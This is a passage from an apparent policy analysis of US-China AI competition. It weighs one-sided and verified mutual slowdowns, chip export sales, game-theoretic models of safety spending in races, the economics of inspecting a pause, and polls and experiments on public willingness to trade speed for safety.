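The argument from a smaller lead is much stronger against a one-sided slowdown. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the objection that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down "absolutely correct". *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), written for people who want a slowdown for ordinary reasons such as jobs, begins by explaining why a unilateral one doesn't work. If American restraint only lets a less careful developer take the lead, the world may be no safer.

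How much less careful would that developer have to be? Suppose that American developers who rush have a chance *x* of losing control of their AI, and that slowing down reduces it to *y*. Suppose also that the slowdown has a chance *p* of letting a Chinese developer reach the dangerous stage first, with a chance *z* of losing control, where *z* is greater than *y*. Then slowing down reduces the overall risk of losing control if

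*p* < (*x* − *y*) / (*z* − *y*).

AI Futures Project has used 75% for *x* and 40% for *y*, purely as an illustration. If a Chinese developer would be exactly as reckless as an American one that is rushing, *z* is also 75%, and slowing down reduces the risk unless China is certain to overtake. If *z* is 90%, slowing down still reduces the risk as long as the chance of China overtaking is below 70%.

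So even a one-sided slowdown can make sense against a careless rival, unless China is very likely to overtake or a Chinese lead would be terrible in itself. Many people believe the latter, which the formula leaves out. Large chip sales would strengthen the objection to slowing down by raising *p*.

### One measure under two leads

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that auditors check how AI companies use their compute, and that companies limit the share they use to make models more capable. The rest would go to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

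Suppose America adopts the cap alone and China continues at its present speed. Larsen and Dean think a year by itself is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up something more lasting. Suppose, generously, that the year cuts the risk posed by American AI from 75% to 40%, AI Futures Project's figures for a different plan. The table uses Alexander's conversion of compute into time, which may also be generous.

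| | Tenfold compute lead | Twofold compute lead |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit: fall in the risk from American AI | 35 percentage points | 35 percentage points |
| Cost: delay to American developers | 12 months | 12 months |
| American lead before the cap | 12–24 months | 4–7 months |
| American lead after the cap | 0–12 months | None; China is 5–8 months ahead |

The cap has the same benefit and takes the same time whether America's lead is tenfold or twofold. A tenfold lead is just about large enough to absorb the delay, but with a twofold lead China gets to the dangerous stage first, and safer American models may arrive too late to help.

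America's lead would shrink less if slower American progress also delayed China, whose companies would have weaker American models to distil or steal. If that delay were six months, a tenfold lead would still leave America 6 to 18 months ahead, while a twofold lead would leave the two countries roughly level. If China accepted the same cap and kept to it, neither lead would shrink.

Chip sales therefore affect some safety policies far more than others. Disclosure and testing rules that add 2% to the cost of training use up three to six days of a lead, whatever its size. That is less than 1% of a tenfold lead and about 3% of a twofold one, so chip sales hardly matter for these rules. They matter most for one-sided slowing, but they also limit a slowdown coordinated among democracies, which in Amodei's view can use up only the lead that American companies hold.

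A verified mutual slowdown doesn't use up America's lead over China, so America could still agree to one even if chip sales shrink that lead. But the sales leave more chips in China for inspectors to account for, and they may give away something America could have traded for the agreement.

Tightening the controls could allow more time for safety work, but it may also have drawbacks. *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the controls have blocked progress on an international safety regime, which can't work without China. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times in September that the Americans who want to slow AI down and the ones who don't both want to contain China (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan before their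 advantage became permanent. A bigger lead could therefore make a crisis more likely, even though it gives American developers more time to be careful.

### The charge of inconsistency

Alexander makes the fullest case that opponents of safety rules are inconsistent. In 2025 he observed that some of the people who warned most loudly that safety rules would lose the race also supported selling Nvidia's chips to China. His main example was David Sacks, then the White House's "AI and crypto czar". He argued that large chip sales would shrink America's lead far more than safety rules would, so someone worried about the race would worry mostly about chips. He concluded that these people weren't analysing the race soberly, but were telling a story about regulation in which a movement with "safety" in its name was a convenient villain.

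Alexander uses the charge to defend safety work, so anyone who uses it to argue that safety work is pointless is reversing Alexander's argument.

The charge also fits some officials better than others. It fits Trump fairly well, since he approved the H200 sales and then rejected a slowdown because he saw AI as a contest with China (Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). It doesn't fit Bessent nearly as well, because his department helped write the November rule against renting chips to Chinese companies, though he then decided that this was enough, saying that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News (2026), in *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*).

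Someone who supports chip sales and opposes safety rules can reconcile the two positions in several ways. The simplest is to argue that Nvidia keeps its best chips for American customers, which the Washington Examiner lists among the arguments for selling. That argument works for small sales but not for very large ones, because enough second-best chips add up to a lot of compute.

A better defence is that winning means getting the world to use American technology. Sacks argued along these lines in 2025, when he complained that the Biden administration's rule on worldwide chip sales was almost 200 pages of regulation that kept even close partners from adopting American technology. On this view, it makes sense to oppose both export controls and safety rules as red tape that loses American companies customers. But customers don't much care if testing delays a model by a few weeks. A person who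 defines winning this way should object mainly to rules that discourage people from using AI, and testing for catastrophic risks doesn't do that.

One can also consistently think that the decisive year will be around 2035. By then any chips China buys today will be obsolete, but if it can't buy them, the chip industry it builds instead may be formidable. Huang's position is similar, since he treats AI that helps build AI as another step in normal development. But on this view there are still nine years left, which leaves time for a few months of testing.

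People combine views on chip exports and safety rules in every possible way. An article in Lawfare rejects two assumptions behind American policy, that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead and that it must not regulate AI because China won't. Bessent took the opposite position in November. Amodei wants both tight export controls and safety rules, and Sacks has opposed both. We therefore can't infer what someone should think about safety from their view on chip sales.

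If officials' decisions on chips don't match their warnings, that is still a reason to give the warnings less weight. Officials see intelligence about China that the public can't, which is the main reason to take their word for how close the race is. The mismatch doesn't weaken the estimates of Huawei's output or the tests of Chinese models.

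## Formal models: how a race changes spending on safety

The formula for when a one-sided slowdown reduces risk treated each country's recklessness as fixed. In a race, recklessness also depends on the rival, because a developer with a competitor close behind has more reason to skip a test. Economists and game theorists have modeled this effect, mostly for companies. Their models can show which assumptions lead to a race that everyone is afraid to leave, but they can't predict what America and China will do.

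### A narrow lead makes the leader less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, the enmity, is how much the team dislikes a rival's success. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

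Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up is indifferent when

*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*,

which gives *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader were any more careful than this, the runner-up would cut corners to overtake it. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

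With a margin of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. The runner-up's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it cuts its safety to 0.2 or lets the leader win. If the margin shrinks to 0.12, the leader's safety falls to 0.2. Halving the enmity to 0.3 then raises it to 0.4.

In this model, chip sales that narrow America's lead make American AI more dangerous even if China never takes the lead. That is a further reason to restrict the sales, and it also makes safety work more urgent. Reducing enmity (*e*) helps only when the lead is smaller than *e*, because a leader with a bigger lead is already fully safe. Below that point, halving enmity doubles the leader's safety, up to a maximum of 1. The narrower the lead, the further enmity has to fall to reach the same level of safety. With a lead of 0.12, it would have to fall to 0.24 to restore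 a safety of 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the runner-up's. If America leads, its safety depends on how much Chinese leaders would dislike an American success. In this model, American talk of winning reduces safety to the extent that it makes Chinese leaders more afraid of losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by AI companies to share enormous profits. Such a promise makes losing less bad, so it should work much like lower enmity. A promise between governments might do the same.

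Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can be dangerous. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
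| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that doesn't know the race is close can't react to it. If teams do know their own capabilities, telling them about their rivals' capabilities can make the race safer when enmity is low and skill matters little. This is hard to apply to America and China, which already know a good deal about each other's AI models.

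The model is crude because it assumes that every gain in safety slows a team by the same amount and that each team chooses only once. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to America and China, and argues that both are cutting safety to the minimum because each sees coming second as an existential threat. Its evidence includes laboratories that closed their safety teams. But a company can close a team for many reasons, and most American laboratories' closest rivals are other American laboratories.

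### When enforcement helps and when it does harm

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses an evolutionary model, in which developers copy whoever is doing better. Unsafe developers work *v* times as fast as safe ones, but with probability *p* they have a disaster and lose everything they would have won.

The simplest case is a short race between two developers, where the prize far exceeds any income earned along the way. The prize is measured per unit of time, so that two safe developers get ½ each. Two unsafe developers finish sooner and get *v*(1 − *p*)/2 each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one gets *v*(1 − *p*), and the safe one gets nothing.

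Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*v*. Safe conduct spreads by itself only if it does better in a population that is half safe and half unsafe, which requires *p* to be greater than 1 − 1/(3*v*). If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast (*v* = 1.5), these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers act safely without rules. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better by acting safely but end up cutting corners, so enforcement helps. Below 33%, they do better by taking the risk, and a rule that stopped them would be harmful. In long races, Han and colleagues also found conditions in which developers are too cautious and should be encouraged to take more risks.

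These thresholds include only the developers' own gains and losses. An AI catastrophe would also hurt people outside the race, so enforcement could be worthwhile at a risk far below 33%. The argument against regulation is much stronger for AI whose failures mainly hurt the company that made it.

### Cheaper chips for one side

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how the price of compute affects safety. In the model, competitors divide spending between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. The researchers calculated the Nash equilibria, in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own spending. When the competitors are alike, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if performance rises faster with spending than safety does.

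Subsidies to one competitor can work better. A large enough subsidy can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, presumably because a competitor that is far ahead can be careful without falling behind. Subsidising the more productive competitor is often best. Subsidising one that is much more worried about safety than the others also usually helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more worried often makes things worse.

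Selling chips to China is a little like subsidising the competitor that is behind, so these results mostly count against such sales. They would favour the sales if Chinese developers were much more careful than American ones. They also suggest judging export controls by whether American developers use some of the resulting advantage to improve safety.

### More competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more companies moves some resources from safety to speed and makes a disaster more likely.

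When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a company would suffer anyway from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). This may be why some executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can.

Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few companies, because some of the extra money goes to safety, but more dangerous when there are many. Limits on compute could therefore make AGI less safe in a race between two players. But this result is about giving more resources to everyone, and chip sales to China mainly help one player.

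The model also gives some support to leading by example, because if a company can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. This conflicts with the reciprocity premise of the race argument, although governments find it harder than companies to make promises that their rivals will believe.

The effect of extra competitors depends on the model's assumptions about the danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. Two players are enough to create the danger, and adding more makes them less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines how much risk is possible in equilibrium. If that is right, merging American laboratories would do little good as long as one American and one Chinese developer remained.

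Competition can also make ordinary products safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers companies that build on the same language model and lose money when it makes mistakes, as a travel agency does when its chatbot gives bad advice. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which would also harm developers that had been careful.

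### Rivals that can watch each other

Models give more hopeful results when developers can observe and respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

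A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's, where *α* is greater than *β*. Suppose that the risk above the threshold is constant, at *λ* per unit of time. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), at the price of the risk *λ*. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − *g*)*α* in growth and avoids *λ* for as long as it stays in front. This gives three outcomes:

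| Risk | What happens |
|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | The firms race, and lasting restraint can't survive. |
| *λ* between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α* | Either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. |
| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing can last, and racing whatever happens cannot. |

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *g* is 0.5 and the effective risk is 0.9. That risk falls between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so either pacing or racing can last. With a discount rate of 3, each firm gets 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race. Both firms would therefore prefer that they both pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.

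In this model, a side that trusts the other to hold back wants to hold back too, as long as it also expects cheating to set off a race. In the prisoner's dilemma, which Matt Sheehan accepts as a description of America and China, it would race despite that trust. Diplomacy that changed only the two sides' expectations could therefore be enough to get both to hold back.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the risk stays at 0.9, the cutoffs become 0.4 and 0.8, and the firms no longer have a stable reason to race. This is probably the best theoretical argument that rivalry is a reason to do safety work. But when capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing because safety would take too long to catch up.

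Fudenberg and Koh say their results might also apply to competition between America and China. But they don't estimate any of the quantities, and a government might care about things other than discounted profits.

They also consider a firm that can hide its progress for *L* units of time, until it releases a model. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. In the example above with constant risk, pacing survives only if *L* is at most about 0.61, which gives the cheating firm a lead of 0.3 units of capability. The unit of time is arbitrary, so 0.61 can't be converted into months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay, and below the lower one, it doesn't survive even a short delay.

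Fudenberg and Koh's argument for transparency seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that ignorance is safest. The results differ because a team in Armstrong's model that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting its own safety, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival they catch racing, so the risk of being seen deters them from starting to race. America and China will watch each other for years, which makes the argument for transparency more relevant to them. The same argument supports letting outside evaluators track the models that laboratories use internally.

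Trust matters even more in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where the danger comes from developing AI further and ends when development stops. Trust here means confidence that the other firm is rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Someone who believes China will never stop can therefore help make the race impossible to stop, even if the belief is false.

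### Why companies race, in numbers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the reasons companies race. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them stand to gain. Gan calculates a hurdle, which is how much one more month of delay must reduce the total risk before a company will accept it:

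hurdle = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning the market, and *π* is the prize as a share of the industry's total potential gain. If one rule set the same pace for everyone, no company would gain a head start and the hurdle would be just *r*.

With three companies, Gan uses 0.25% for *r*, 0.075 for *κ* and 0.5 for *π*, which gives a hurdle of about 8.3%. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, and another 0.5 points arise because each company counts only a third of the risk it creates. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5 points. The companies therefore demand 33 times as much risk reduction for a month's delay as they would under a common rule.

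The model follows AI from the point where it automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field.

| | Share of compute spent on capability research | Length of this period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company counts all the risk it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
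| No contest, but each company counts only its share of the risk | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if it is removed before the other cause of racing, but only 39% if it is removed afterward, because the two causes strengthen each other. The average of the two figures is 65%, which falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

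These numbers illustrate how the model works and don't measure anything about real companies. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing companies would use half their compute for capability research and chose *κ* to produce that result. That choice largely determines the contest's share of the hurdle. The model also leaves out income from customers.

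Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits. The accord leaves each company free to choose its speed, so in the model the race doesn't slow down. If the audits pushed every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The companies would also feel safe enough to race harder, putting all the remaining 75% of their compute into capability research. With a common limit on speed, the same amount of safety research would reduce the risk to about 4%. These results support limiting speed as well as auditing, but the model can't predict how many dangerous systems the audits would catch.

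In the model, if one company slows to the coordinated pace, its two rivals cut the share of compute they devote to capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what a rule for all three companies would achieve.

Publishing every research finding immediately would also slow the companies to the coordinated pace, since nobody could get ahead. Gan leaves out foreign rivals here, who could also read the findings. Foreign rivals are a problem for the common rule too, because in Gan's two-country model, American companies that slowed to 0.06% would fall behind a foreign rival after about 14 months.

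### How long a verified pause could last

That model comes from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*. It has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs

(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months to catch up, where *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Copying slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. In Gan's full model, which also lets research speed up, a six-month lead lets the leader stop for 12 months.

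Gan estimates the chance that either country causes a catastrophe:

| | If the first country to finish can end the danger from the other | If the other country's AI stays dangerous until it also finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

A one-sided pause loses almost all its benefit unless the leader can protect everyone afterwards. Many people who want America to win probably assume, without saying so, that the leader could do this.

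The model also supports a version of the race argument. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe, but raises the overall chance from 80% to 97% if the follower keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up. But requiring the leader to spend 25% of its compute on safety research, with the extra compute taken from what would otherwise serve customers, lowers the overall chance to 57% without reducing its lead. Safety rules can therefore help or hurt in a race, depending mainly on whether they take compute from capability research.

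For a mutual pause, Gan asks when each country would keep its word. Both are better off pausing than racing, but each would gain most by cheating successfully. Gan values a mutual pause at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and a race at 1. If *m* is the rate at which inspectors detect cheating and *w* is the number of months in which the other country can still respond, the cheat escapes with probability e^(−*mw*). Complying pays if

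2.5 ≥ 1 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*),

which means that *mw* must be at least 0.383. With 12 months to respond, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheat. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, although a country that cheated anyway would still succeed two times in three.

Inspections cost money, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing. At Gan's assumed price, they can afford enough inspection only while a country has at least 6.9 months to respond to cheating. That time shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 after two years, because both countries keep installing chips and a country that starts cheating later catches up sooner. The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the price of inspections extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out any agreement. If both countries also do the same amount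 of verified safety research, the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

Chip sales matter a great deal here. In the baseline, the follower does its own research as fast as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute, and China has much more than that. Gan also reports results for followers that research faster and copy less. Since research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, these cases roughly match estimates of China's installed compute, if both countries use their chips equally well and devote the same share of them to research.

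| Ratio of American to Chinese installed compute | Time for China to catch up at the start of a pause | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|---|
| About 60 (Gan's baseline) | 12.0 months | 18.9 months |
| About 14 | 9.1 months | 8.0 months |
| About 6 | 7.6 months | 2.5 months |
| 2 | 6.0 months | No agreement is possible |

A smaller compute lead makes a verified pause harder to enforce, so large chip sales could damage even the kind of agreement that seems least exposed to them, but they don't make it hopeless. Gan's formula gives about 11 months for a twofold lead if inspections cost half as much, which is a reason to work on better inspection methods. Limiting copying also helps, since halving it in the baseline adds 2.9 months to the time China needs to catch up, compared with 1.3 months from halving the growth of China's research capacity.

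The dates are not forecasts, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides some of the values. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious loss in itself. In the baseline, a follower that cheats from the start still finishes after the leader, so a government that cared only about finishing first would have much less to fear.

### What it would take to apply the models

The models' results differ partly because their assumptions differ about what rivals can win, who suffers from a disaster and what rivals can see.

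| Model | Prize | Who suffers from a disaster | What rivals can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | One winner, though losers may still benefit | Everyone | Nothing, their own capability or everyone's |
| Han and colleagues | One winner in a short race | The unsafe developer | Who is doing better |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Continuing profits, higher for whoever is ahead | Both firms | Everything, immediately or after a delay |
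| Gan, on companies | A prize that an early arrival is more likely to win | Every company | Nothing they can respond to |
| Gan, on countries | Strategic control | Both countries | Cheating, if inspectors find it in time |

Racing is most tempting when the winner takes everything and progress is secret, so rivals can't respond to it. Restraint is much easier to sustain when the leader earns only somewhat higher profits and rivals can see each other's progress. If a disaster would harm every country, each has a reason to be careful, but a careful country can still suffer from its rival's disaster, which weakens the reward for being careful alone.

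The models also treat each country or company as a single player, but America and China each have several frontier laboratories that compete with one another. An American laboratory might cut its safety testing to keep up with an American rival, and a domestic rule would then help even if China did nothing.

Some of the quantities needed to apply the models to America and China are partly known. America leads China by roughly three to nine months and has about six to fourteen times as much installed compute. Researchers could learn more about how much of China's progress comes from copying, for example by checking whether that progress slows when American companies block distillation. Gan's baseline figure of 81% follows only from the assumed lead and catch-up time. Researchers could also measure how long laboratories use models internally before releasing them, and run trial inspections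 to find out how quickly inspectors notice a hidden training run and how much the inspections cost.

It would be much harder to find out how much an extra month of safety work reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The models depend on this number more than any other, and they all assume a value for it. They also depend on how bad each government thinks the other's success would be compared with a catastrophe. Leaders have reasons to exaggerate that in public and may not have made up their minds in private.

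## Surveys, experiments and simulation games

To learn how much safety people would give up to stay ahead of China, pollsters have asked the American public to choose between safety and speed. Researchers have also watched people make that choice in paid experiments and role-playing games. Nobody can poll the American and Chinese governments on the same question.

### Polls that make people choose

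Gallup ran the best-known poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, Eric Schmidt's private successor to the government commission on AI. Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* dates it to 25 April–5 May 2025. Gallup asked a nationally representative sample of adults what the government should prioritise, and 80% wanted it to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats chose the rules.

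Schmidt's group wants America to win the competition, so it had little reason to seek this answer. But the wording probably made people more likely to give it. Gallup asked about keeping rules, which sounds safer than adding them, and combined AI safety with data security, which people may want for different reasons. The question also didn't mention China.

Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked voters to weigh caution against staying ahead of "countries like China". Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a Change Research poll that went further and asked voters whether they would accept possibly losing the lead to China. The table compares these two polls with the Gallup poll and with a Harris poll from The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*.

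| Poll | Who answered | Choice | Result | China in the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | US adults | Maintain safety and data rules, or develop AI as fast as possible | 80% to 9% | No |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | US public | Companies should get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance rapidly | 77% to 23% | No |
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% | Yes |
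| Change Research, 3–7 April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if the lead may go to China, or not | A majority for stricter rules | Yes |

Naming China in the question doesn't seem to change the answers much. Excluding people who were unsure, 90% favored caution in the Gallup poll, 77% in the Harris poll and 80% in the Fox News poll, the only one of the three that mentioned China. The Gallup and Harris results are further from each other than either is from the Fox News result. These polls can't separate any effect of naming China from the effects of other wording.

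There is slight evidence that naming China matters to Republicans. In March 2025 Change Research asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally, and most voters in each party group still wanted the rules. For the 2026 question about China, Swartz says only that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. But the two questions were asked a year apart, and losing the lead is a worse outcome than being less competitive.

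Most Americans do think it's important to lead in AI. In the spring of 2025 RAND asked 2,000 of them to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6. The same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) treats this as strong support for the White House's position, but RAND didn't ask what people would give up for the lead. In the Gallup poll, 79% thought it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries, and most of them must also have chosen the safety rules.

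More recent answers are less emphatic. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed on 22–28 June called American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important and 22% not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% to 34%), and people over 64 were more likely to do so than those under 30 (56% to 26%).

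Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is more advanced in AI, while only 12% think America is. Compute estimates and model tests show the reverse. Pew's finding makes the Change Research result harder to interpret, because someone who thinks China is already ahead may not think stricter rules would make America lose a lead.

Advocacy groups have published polls with similar results. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers whose jobs AI threatens. More respondents supported guardrails than said American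 leadership over China in technology was important. This is weaker evidence than a forced choice would provide, because respondents could support both.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025 and found them receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still backed all five domestic AI regulation proposals in the survey. Many people therefore support regulation even when they have considered its possible costs.

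None of the four forced-choice questions gives the size of either risk. A person who accepts slower development might be imagining a delay of a week or of ten years, and respondents face no consequences for either answer. The polls are good evidence that the public doesn't demand speed whatever the consequences. But a legislator can't tell from them whether voters would accept a particular delay, or whether they would still accept it after China released a better model.

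Pollsters seem not to have asked whether chip sales make safety rules pointless. The closest result comes from the advocacy group American Compass, which surveyed 1,000 people in May 2026. Seventy percent chose the statement that the Communist Party controls both China's companies and its military, so anything that helps one can also help the other. People who believe that have a reason to oppose chip sales, but the result doesn't show what they think of safety testing.

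Evidence from China is thinner. The Jamestown Foundation published a survey of 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities, who leaned towards the view that safe AI requires cooperation between America and China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers seven countries and finds support for regulating AI highest in China, Britain and the United States. It also reports a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between policies with randomly varied features, to measure how much each feature mattered to them. In the pooled results from all seven countries, people preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. These results count against the idea that only Westerners worry about AI. But Chinese respondents may be careful about what they tell researchers, and neither they nor students at two elite universities set Chinese government policy.

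### What happens when researchers change the message

An experiment that shows people different messages at random can isolate the effect of talking about China, which comparing polls can't do. The research group GovAI ran one for a report it published in January 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. Some Americans read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official. Others read that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. A control group read no article.

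Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

The message about staying ahead of China had little effect on either answer. Only the warning with Musk's quotation had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%, but it didn't noticeably increase support for cooperation. The warning with Hawking's quotation, which appealed to common humanity, also did little. GovAI tested three messages on two statements and found only one effect out of a possible six, so it would be unwise to base a communications strategy on it.

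The null result for the nationalist message is also less informative than it looks. All respondents, including the control group, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between America and China was beginning. GovAI therefore tested whether an extra argument about the race changed minds, not whether mentioning the race did.

Most respondents to GovAI's survey didn't see military investment and cooperation as opposites. Their views on one were almost unrelated to their views on the other (the correlation was −0.05). People who read Musk's warning were more likely to treat the two as a choice. The race argument may work similarly, by persuading people who would otherwise want both safety and leadership that they have to choose.

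Legislators' reactions matter more than the public's in the short run. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators. They randomly varied whether the email contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and whether it emphasised competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar.

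Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, report that stories raised engagement by 30% over the background email, about as much as expert information did. The competition emails did no better than the ethics emails, regardless of the legislator's party. This is one of the few studies of what politicians do rather than what they say, but a click shows only that a legislator was interested. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and legislators have since heard the argument about China many times.

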